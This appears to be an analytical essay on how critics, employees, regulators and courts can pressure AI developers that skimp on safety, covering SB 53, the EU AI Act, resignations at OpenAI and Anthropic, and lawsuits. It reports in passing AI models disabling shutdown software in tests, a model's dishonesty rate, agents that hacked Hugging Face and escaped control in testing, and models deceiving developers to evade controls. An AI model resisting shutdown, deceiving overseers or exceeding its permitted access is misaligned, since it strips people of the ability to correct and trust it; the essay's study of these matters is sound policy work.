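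Only a few developers build the most advanced AI models, and critics single them out because of what they have done. Even if public criticism has a large effect in another industry, it might not have one in AI. Inspectors can measure factory emissions in much the same way everywhere, whereas AI developers choose many of the tests whose results they publish.

A safety index that repeatedly grades developers is the closest thing AI has to a regular public record. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest developers had weakened key commitments by the index's July 2026 edition. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. The next day, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 without a model card. We can't know whether the companies would have weakened their commitments further without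 the index.

### When the critic is a competitor

Barak wrote that he had hesitated to comment on Grok because he worked for a competitor, OpenAI, and insisted that "it's not about competition". He may well have been sincere, but OpenAI would still benefit if customers left xAI, and a listener who can't check the accusation has to take that into account.

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that A skimped on safety. Suppose also that an independent critic would accuse A 90% of the time if it had skimped and 10% of the time if it hadn't. That critic's accusation should raise the customer's estimate to 90%. If a competitor would accuse A 90% of the time if it had skimped but 60% of the time if it hadn't, its accusation should raise the estimate only to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a critic can be right and still persuade few people.

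The suspicion grows when companies ask for rules that would restrict cheaper competitors. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic warned US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, found the timing of American calls for a slower pace "very suspicious" because those models were undercutting American prices, though she believes the companies' safety concerns are real. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute agrees that many of them are genuine, but fears that the companies could form a "safety cartel".

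An accusation can be true even if the accuser has a commercial motive. Anyone could check whether xAI had published a system card for Grok 4, so it didn't matter for that part of Barak's complaint that he worked for a rival. His motive mattered much more for his doubts about xAI's safety training, which outsiders couldn't examine. A developer that wants to accuse a rival should therefore make only claims that others can verify, or give its evidence to an independent group that can investigate. Researchers who resign in protest may be easier to believe because they give up pay to speak.

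Critics are open to the same charge. OpenAI released its Deep Research model weeks before publishing its card, and published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider that a frontier model. Anthropic came first in the July 2026 index with only a C+, and OpenAI got a C. Marks was wise to admit other labs' failings, since xAI could easily have pointed them out. A company that criticises a rival for a late card should be ready to show when it published its own.

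### Developers with little to lose and developers that disclose a lot

Critics can put pressure on a developer by threatening its reputation for safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so only after the press had revealed terms that stopped people from criticising the company. But according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, when Reuters asked xAI about an edition of the index that criticised AI companies, it received the apparently automated reply "Legacy media lies". Customers who choose a model mainly for its price or speed may not care about a bad safety grade either.

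The standard may also carry less weight in another country. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, failing grades in its summer 2025 index, but acknowledged that voluntary self-governance and information-sharing are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China already had rules for advanced AI, so its companies relied less on voluntary promises. A critic there might have more effect by citing a legal duty or national standard than by citing a pledge the company never made.

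In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of Chinese AI developers' safety disclosures. It examined 857 models that nine companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the companies had published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and that nine, or about 1%, had results available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases.

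The researchers counted a result only if it concerned matters such as harmful answers, privacy or dangerous capabilities, so a general statement that the company had tested its model did not qualify. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that they didn't apply one model's result to its other sizes and versions. They included 116 research models and 741 models meant for products. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies, because companies name and count their versions differently. It also stressed that a missing result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, and it gave no comparable figure for American developers.

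Critics of the 813 releases without a disclosure can complain only that the disclosure is missing. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model with a system card that mentioned no safety tests, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the omission but had to allow that the company might have run some tests privately. A developer that publishes results gives critics much more material. The 43% dishonesty rate for Grok 4 is public only because xAI reported it. OpenAI disclosed that its Astra model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which allowed Tom's Hardware to report the problem.

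Public criticism can discourage openness. A developer that expects to lose more reputation by publishing a poor safety result than by staying silent will keep the result to itself. Critics can change that by treating unexplained silence at least as harshly as a poor result, and by giving developers credit for disclosure even when criticizing what it reveals.

Outside testing also makes silence less useful to a developer, because testers can gather evidence against it without its cooperation. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model in October 2026 through the interface available to any customer, with no funding from DeepSeek. The model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests that warned of an imminent shutdown, but in only 2% when the testers explicitly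 told it to allow one. Fangcun also found the model safer than earlier versions in several tests. It cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its normal behaviour could differ.

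## Using staff departures and refusals to join

An employee who works on a model's safety tests knows whether the company has run them. In the dispute over Grok 4, researchers at rival companies could see that xAI had published no results but could only guess what it had tested. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, was in a better position to judge his employer because he had overseen the safety reports on 12 major releases and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework.

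Experienced staff are also scarce. Anthropic warned investors that it might fail to keep key employees, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company's revenue over the previous year was $6.6 million per employee, though that average is a poor guide to what it would lose if any one person left. Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, so the company may now find an ordinary programmer easier to replace, but it still needs people who can decide what to build and recognise when a test result is wrong.

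### Leaving, refusing and threatening

Staff can leave in protest, refuse to join, or threaten to leave unless something changes. Only the last is strictly a threat, because the company can still avoid the loss by behaving differently. A resignation has already imposed its loss, so it can deter the next breach only if managers expect more people to follow.

A candidate who refuses to join loses less than an employee who quits, since the candidate has no unvested shares to give up. The company may never learn the reason, though, unless the candidate gives it. A candidate can also give the company a reason to comply by offering to join on a condition, for example once it has published its overdue test results. But candidates know less than staff about what happens inside the company, and a company with plenty of good applicants can hire someone else.

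In the one-round example, developer A gains 2 if it alone skimps. Suppose 30 researchers say they will resign if A skimps, and each resignation would reduce A's payoff by 0.1. If A expects half of them to resign, it expects to lose 1.5 and skimps anyway. If it expects 80% to resign, the expected loss is 2.4 and A doesn't skimp. Researchers who would leave whatever A did add nothing to the threat, because A can't keep them by not skimping.

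The most successful threat by staff to leave an AI company was over the dismissal of its chief executive, not over cutting corners on safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and he was back within days. The board could meet the demand, almost everyone had signed, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they had relatively little to lose by leaving. The people who resigned over safety in 2024 and 2026 mostly acted alone and set no conditions for staying.

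### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI's superalignment team studied how people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. The Decoder, citing Vox, reported a loss of trust in Altman and at least seven departures since the previous November among employees working on the safety of such systems. OpenAI had dismissed two of the seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks.

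Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the few months before August, according to Fortune (2024). Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company.

OpenAI dismantled its superalignment team in May 2024 and set up a Safety and Security Committee later that month. Fortune's *OpenAI announces new safety board* (2024) covered the change. The committee was a poor substitute for what the staff who left had wanted, because it reviews decisions and doesn't do the team's research.

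The departures led to a clearer concession on the terms of leaving. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the seven, refused to sign and expected to lose his. After the press revealed the terms, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise. This reduced the financial risk of leaving and speaking out, but it didn't oblige OpenAI to do any more safety work.

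*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a similar accusation against Anthropic. Relying on accounts from former employees, a critic claims that the company used concealed non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and dropped them only after the criticism of OpenAI.

Confidentiality terms also limit what departing staff can prove. VentureBeat reported that in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "Right to Warn", asking AI companies to protect staff who raise safety concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories accused the companies of recklessness but gave few details. The signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Unless the law or the employer lets departing staff disclose more,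 the public may learn that they are worried but not have enough information to check whether they are right.

Some employees kept pressing their company to change after they left. Twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to hear them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and Fortune reports that several of them then signed an open letter against its plans to restructure.

### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

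Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, so he got none.

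However, Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared it would as the pressure to win increased. His resignation was therefore a protest against the race, and Anthropic could not have avoided it just by keeping its existing safeguards. Although he blamed both Anthropic and OpenAI, only Anthropic lost a researcher when he resigned.

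According to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon urged researchers across the industry to "call for different conditions". He suggested that slowing the race might require agreements between rivals or a temporary ban on some advances in capability. This came closer to a threat, but he did not say what researchers should do if their employers refused.

Amodei published his plan for a slower pace, including the commitment on outside evaluators, four days after Coxon resigned. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, credits Coxon with setting off a "preference cascade", in which people voice an opinion once they see others voicing it. The timing fits that account, but Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About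 Dangers of AI Development* (2026), so Coxon may have brought a planned announcement forward or had no effect on it.

Any effect he had was limited. In October, Anthropic filed its prospectus for selling shares to the public, and thezvi concludes from it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will accept the evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The later delay to its next model's pretraining is some evidence against that conclusion, though it isn't clear whether staff pressure contributed.

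### Dismissals and a resignation at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In their open letter to the company's safety bodies, they said they feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Korbak said he was told his dismissal was about how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

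OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It said it had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, but did not say what it was. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's is right, other employees may now hesitate to talk to an evaluator. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that only weeks earlier, Korbak had written that he was "very happy" to be allowed to criticise his employer.

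OpenAI responded to the letter's requests in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would give details within weeks, and it agreed that keeping models open to monitoring requires an industry-wide commitment. But the researchers had asked OpenAI to keep an existing promise about outside assessors, so the reply added little more than a rough date.

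Robinson's resignation became public in the same weeks, and he explained it in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He worried less than Coxon about extinction and more about ordinary engineering discipline. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he wrote, he had never knowingly met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to draw on such expertise, and to hold off on much more capable systems until new science could ensure that the systems would behave well unobserved. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct".

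Robinson's first demand is easy to check, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI starts hiring such people. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* summarises OpenAI's reply, which mentioned stronger security, more outside evaluation and better monitoring, but no such hiring. OpenAI partly addressed his second demand by saying that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests, but it did so on 28 September, five days before Robinson's essay, so his public criticism can't explain the decision.

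Robinson thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies, which suggests he did not expect resignations alone to change OpenAI.

### The warnings of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models altogether, and staff told Mills they feared executives would put profit first. A warning like this puts pressure on a company, but it becomes a threat only when staff say what they will do if the company ignores it.

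OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to the delay in pretraining. Both companies had taken these steps before Mills published the article, so the article can't have caused them, but the employees behind the article may have, by arguing for the steps internally. Successful objections inside a company often leave no public trace, so resignations probably look more important in the public record, compared with staying and objecting, than they are.

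Anthropic's spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Staff who object only to a public release could therefore stop the release and still leave much of the danger in place.

### What the staff figures can show

The departure of half a safety team within months is striking, but we can't tell from that alone why they left. Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That is a net gain of about seven people a day, which suggests that Anthropic has little trouble recruiting in general. But we can't tell from net growth how many people left or whether the company could replace its most experienced researchers.

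Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic are particularly hard to interpret, because people could have moved for safety, pay or both. In 2025 Anthropic bought back shares from staff at a valuation of $61.5 billion, as The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported. By October 2026 some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much. Neither the money someone made by moving nor the reason they gave is therefore enough to show why they moved.

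Coxon's departure is better evidence of his motives, because he gave up money and left the industry. To study larger numbers of staff, a researcher could compare how often safety staff and equally well-paid engineers left the same company before and after a suspected breach. If half the safety staff left but only a tenth of the engineers did, pay would be a poor explanation.

### How equity changes the price of leaving

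On 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on paper, and staff could already exercise $50.1 billion of them. The remaining $48.1 billion would come to about $9 million each if spread evenly over the 5,300 people employed three months later. Actual holdings vary a great deal, and the filing doesn't show who holds what. Still, many employees would probably lose a lot by leaving before their options vest.

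Unvested equity also weakens the threat of resignation when skipping safety work raises a company's share price, because employees would then give up more money if they resigned over it.

Vested shares have a more mixed effect. Employees who can sell them can better afford to quit, but those who leave and still own shares may hesitate to say anything that would lower the price. In April 2026 Anthropic bought back $4.66 billion of shares from selected holders, including some former employees. The terms of its stock market listing let eligible current and former staff transfer up to 10% of their covered shares from the first trading day.

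Anthropic's employees also have a formal vote on some matters while they stay. Mowshowitz explains that special Class E shares give them votes roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. On his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors and has no financial stake in the company. Employees could therefore use their votes to strengthen an outside check or to help the founders override one.

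### Who stays behind and where leavers go

The people most likely to resign over skimped safety work are often those who argued for that work within the company. Suppose 8 of the 20 people who review a launch would object to skipping a test. If 4 of those 8 resign and only 1 of their replacements would object, the number of objectors falls to 5. The company loses experienced staff, but it can also skip the next test more easily.

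OpenAI may be in some danger of this. Its safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, left before Robinson did, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. The company had also divided responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risks among senior staff in existing teams, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports. Fewer of the people who built up OpenAI's safety work remained to defend it, though neither change proves that the work got worse.

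A departing employee's job therefore matters a great deal. Coxon helped to make models more capable, so when he left, Anthropic lost some speed and probably little of its safety work. Robinson oversaw the reports in which OpenAI told the public what was wrong with its models. He was the lead writer of the report on Astra, which Mowshowitz thinks was full of warnings for anyone willing to see them. If Robinson's successor writes less candid reports, outsiders will find it harder to detect the next breach.

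Where a departing researcher goes next also matters. Joining a careful rival may strengthen its safety work, but can also help it go faster, which puts more pressure on everyone else. A group of OpenAI employees quit in 2021 and founded Anthropic, which has presented itself from the start as the more responsible developer and has also become one of OpenAI's main competitors. People disagree about whether Anthropic has made the race safer, but its founders' departure from OpenAI didn't take their skills out of the race.

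### Staying to object

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. A critic in his position can keep working on the problem, see what the company is doing and argue against a decision before managers make it. Achiam's response to Robinson is another example of an employee conceding a criticism without leaving.

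Coxon and Robinson had concluded that the companies' direction was unacceptable, and each drew far more attention by leaving than most employees get by staying. An employee who objects but stays keeps contributing to work they consider reckless, and managers can point to them as evidence that the company takes safety seriously. The dismissals at OpenAI, whatever the reason for them, were a reminder that an employer can also dismiss such an employee at any time.

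Safety staff whom managers listen to have a fairly strong case for staying, because their replacements may care less about safety. The case is much weaker for people who mainly make models more capable. Both groups could put more pressure on a company by threatening jointly to leave before anyone resigns. For example, they could announce that they will leave within 30 days if the company releases its next model before outside evaluators have finished the tests it promised. The company would know how to keep them, and a careful rival could make the threat more believable by offering them safety jobs.

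## Reporting the offender to regulators

An employee who knows that a company skipped a safety test can also tell a regulator. A regulator with the right powers can demand the test records, which a journalist can only ask for, and a court can then fine the company or order it to change its conduct. None of this requires another developer to speed up. However, a report achieves little unless the law required the test and an official decides to act.

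Anyone thinking of reporting a developer should first identify the duty it may have broken and who enforces that duty. They need to know both before they can decide what evidence to collect and whether to report in confidence or in public.

### Finding a duty and its enforcer

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The AGORA database of AI laws has its full text (*California SB 53*, 2025). A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework for its most capable models and comply with it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

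New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on developers of about the same size and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce any serious risks they pose across the EU, secure them and report serious incidents.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | When it applies | Protection for informants |
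|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | From January 2026 | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; a general state law covers other employees |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027 | New York's general labour law |
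| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | EU whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors, former staff and job applicants |

Older laws may also apply. California can sue over unfair or fraudulent business practices, whether or not AI is involved. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has similar powers across the United States and began investigating AI developers in 2026, but an investigation doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

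The reporting duties have large gaps. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. So a serious hack that injured nobody might not count. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill shows that legislators narrowed several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

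### Assembling the evidence

The easiest breach to prove is a document missing at launch. SpaceXAI, for example, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and published its model card six days later. SB 53 requires a safety summary before or at release, so the company may have broken the law. An informant would need only dated copies of the launch announcement and the card, plus evidence that the required information wasn't elsewhere on the company's website.

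SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and outsiders would struggle to establish whether a SpaceXAI model passed that threshold. SpaceXAI knows the total better than anyone else, and the attorney general could demand it. A report therefore doesn't have to prove every element of a breach, but it should separate what the informant has seen from what only an investigation could confirm.

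Reporting a breach of a developer's own framework takes more work. The informant has to find the version in force on the release date, identify the safeguard it required and compare that with what the developer did. The informant needs dated copies because a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 also gives some legal force to the conditions in a relaxation clause. If OpenAI's framework includes such a clause, the company can lower its safeguards in response to a rival without breaking the law. But if it did so without first confirming the rival's conduct and acknowledging the change, California could seek a penalty. The law holds developers to what they wrote, so it constrains a developer less if its framework promises little.

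### Choosing a confidential or public route

SB 53 protects covered staff who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report. A developer may not punish them for reporting or make them sign a contract that prevents it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

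The list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists, rival companies or private evaluators such as METR. An employee in Korbak's position would have a clearer claim to protection for giving information to the attorney general than to METR. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections before passing it, according to the California State Assembly. The EU directive is broader, though it is less clear how much it would help an engineer working in San Francisco.

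Confidentiality protects informants and keeps dangerous technical details from spreading, but it also prevents the public from seeing whether officials act on a report. Incident reports to California's emergency office are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must review developers' incident reports about their own models but only "may" review reports from the public, presumably including a rival's. An outsider with no job to protect often has good reason to send the evidence privately and say publicly which duty the report concerns.

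### Fines and revenue

Anthropic's revenue per employee implies total revenue of about $35 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in enough to cover the maximum SB 53 penalty every 15 minutes, and New York's $3 million maximum every 45 minutes. A fine of 3% under the EU AI Act would be about $1.05 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

Suppose that skipping a test lets a company of that size release a model early and gain 1% of its annual revenue, or $350 million. California would have to prove 350 separate violations for SB 53 penalties to cancel that gain. Its legislators considered a maximum of $10 million per violation before settling on $1 million, but the higher maximum would still have required 35 violations. The maximum EU fine would outweigh the gain if the company thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of paying it.

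These comparisons leave out legal costs and damage to the company's reputation, which may well exceed the fine. The penalty also weighs more on a smaller developer. If a company's annual revenue is $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of it.

### Orders to stop

When a company gains more from a breach than the maximum fine, an order to stop is more useful than a fine because it cuts off the gain. In the one-round example, suppose a regulator makes developer A withdraw its model halfway through the round, and A earns nothing afterwards. A gets 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 it would have got from restraint. If harm builds up evenly, the order also reduces the harm to outsiders from 4 to 2, while a fine alone would leave it at 4.

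Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but only in the European market. California's SB 53 provides for fines but not for taking models off the market. It leaves other legal remedies in place, so the state can still use its older laws to ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something.

Withdrawing a product isn't enough when the danger comes from models still in development, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. Florida's attorney general therefore asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless it had third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Under that request, OpenAI could at least resume work by accepting oversight.

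In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out their case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. If the groups won, the order could slow the whole race, but it would do little to deter any one company from cutting corners, because a careful developer would have to stop along with a careless one.

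### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026 (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026). It was the first model the company treated as High risk for cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports The Midas Project's claim that OpenAI appeared to have released a model without safeguards required by its own framework. The framework required these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. If the claim is correct, OpenAI failed to comply with its framework a month after SB 53 made compliance a legal duty.

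OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It wrote in the system card that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the system card was meant to clarify it.

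The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, less capable model had already led global tests of autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and didn't find the wording ambiguous.

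The dispute depends on whether high cyber risk alone triggered the safeguards. If it did, the results of the autonomy tests are irrelevant, and OpenAI's best defence fails. If the framework also required autonomy to trigger them, the defence depends on whether the substitute tests were good enough to rule autonomy out. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. An honest misreading of the framework might therefore reduce the penalty without removing the violation.

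OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met it. A regulator could at least have interpreted the rule independently. But when Nolan asked the attorney general's office, it said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

Since then, the office's public steps against OpenAI have centred on the Hugging Face attack. It opened a formal investigation and, around the end of September, served a subpoena (a legal demand for information), which it announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November the state sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither is for a breach of SB 53.

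One of the state's allegations, that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, resembles the Midas Project's. The state may have chosen the older laws because they offer stronger remedies. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The fines alone would be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts them at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though a court could count violations differently.

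### What an investigation can bring out

California says that during the investigation OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times in testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Not all of these incidents were attacks on other organisations.

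California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. Even if California is right, OpenAI may have held back because it had good lawyers rather than because it had something to hide. Either way, officials who have the power to demand evidence may not get it quickly.

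Informants who have seen a developer's records can tell officials what to ask for. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's lawyers have invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

### Delay

Some officials responded quickly to the attack. OpenAI announced it on 21 July, and by 4 August a group of states had written to the company. Their letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), faulted OpenAI for not confirming that its test environment was isolated. California sued just under four months after OpenAI's announcement, which is fast for a government, though a ruling could take much longer. By the time California sued, OpenAI had already paused some of its training twice and announced that Astra had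 reached the Critical level.

A penalty deters less when it is delayed. If developer A's discount factor is 0.8 and the penalty comes two rounds later, the penalty needed in the one-round example rises from 2 to 2/0.8², or about 3.1. If A also thinks it has a 50% chance of escaping the penalty, this doubles to about 6.3. With the same chance of escape, a less patient developer with a discount factor of 0.5 would be deterred only by a penalty above 16. SB 53 sets a fixed maximum penalty, which can't be raised to make up for the delay.

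A court can grant a temporary injunction before deciding the whole case. But judges will want strong evidence before they stop a company's main work, and early in a case the company still has most of that evidence.

### Political pressure

California has a large financial interest in its AI companies. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued OpenAI, which is some evidence of independence, though an elected attorney general may gain votes by taking on an unpopular company.

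Federal politics could weaken state enforcement. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development and signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could remove some or all of the duties it imposes. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports that 36 state attorneys general opposed one such proposal in November 2025. The FTC is more directly exposed to federal politics because the president appoints its commissioners.

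Sending the same evidence to several authorities reduces the risk that it will be suppressed. A US president might discourage a federal agency from acting on it but has no say over the European Commission, and a state attorney general answers to different voters.

### When the informant is a competitor

A rival developer has the expertise to recognise a skipped test and a strong reason to report it. A developer that reports on its own also avoids the antitrust questions that a joint boycott would raise. But the public complaints against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face attack came from a watchdog, state officials and nonprofits, and none appears to have begun with a safety report from a rival. Hugging Face did alert OpenAI to the attack, but it did so as the victim. A confidential report from a rival might never become public, so the lack of a public case doesn't show that developers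 never report each other.

Developers have a reason to hesitate before reporting a rival. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, and the nonprofits that sued OpenAI sued them too. A developer that reports a rival may be investigated next. That risk is smallest for developers with good records, whose reports would also be the most useful.

A careless or dishonest developer could still use a report to slow a competitor down. Suppose an investigation of an innocent developer A distracts it enough to gain developer B 0.5. If the regulator investigates every report, B profits from a false one. If the regulator first asks for evidence it can check, and so dismisses nine out of ten unfounded reports, B's expected gain falls to 0.05. Even a small loss of standing with the regulator would then make the false report unprofitable.

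A rival can rarely supply evidence that a company has faked or skipped an internal test. If regulators dismissed every unsupported claim, they would miss some of the worst breaches. They could instead start by asking the company for something narrow, such as the dated results of one named test, which an honest developer could provide in a day.

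## Withholding access, partnerships and supplies

A company can stop doing business with a careless developer without convincing a regulator or waiting for a court. Unless its contract says otherwise, it can refuse to sell to, buy from or invest in the developer on evidence too weak to support a fine. Agreeing with other companies to refuse together is legally riskier than acting alone.

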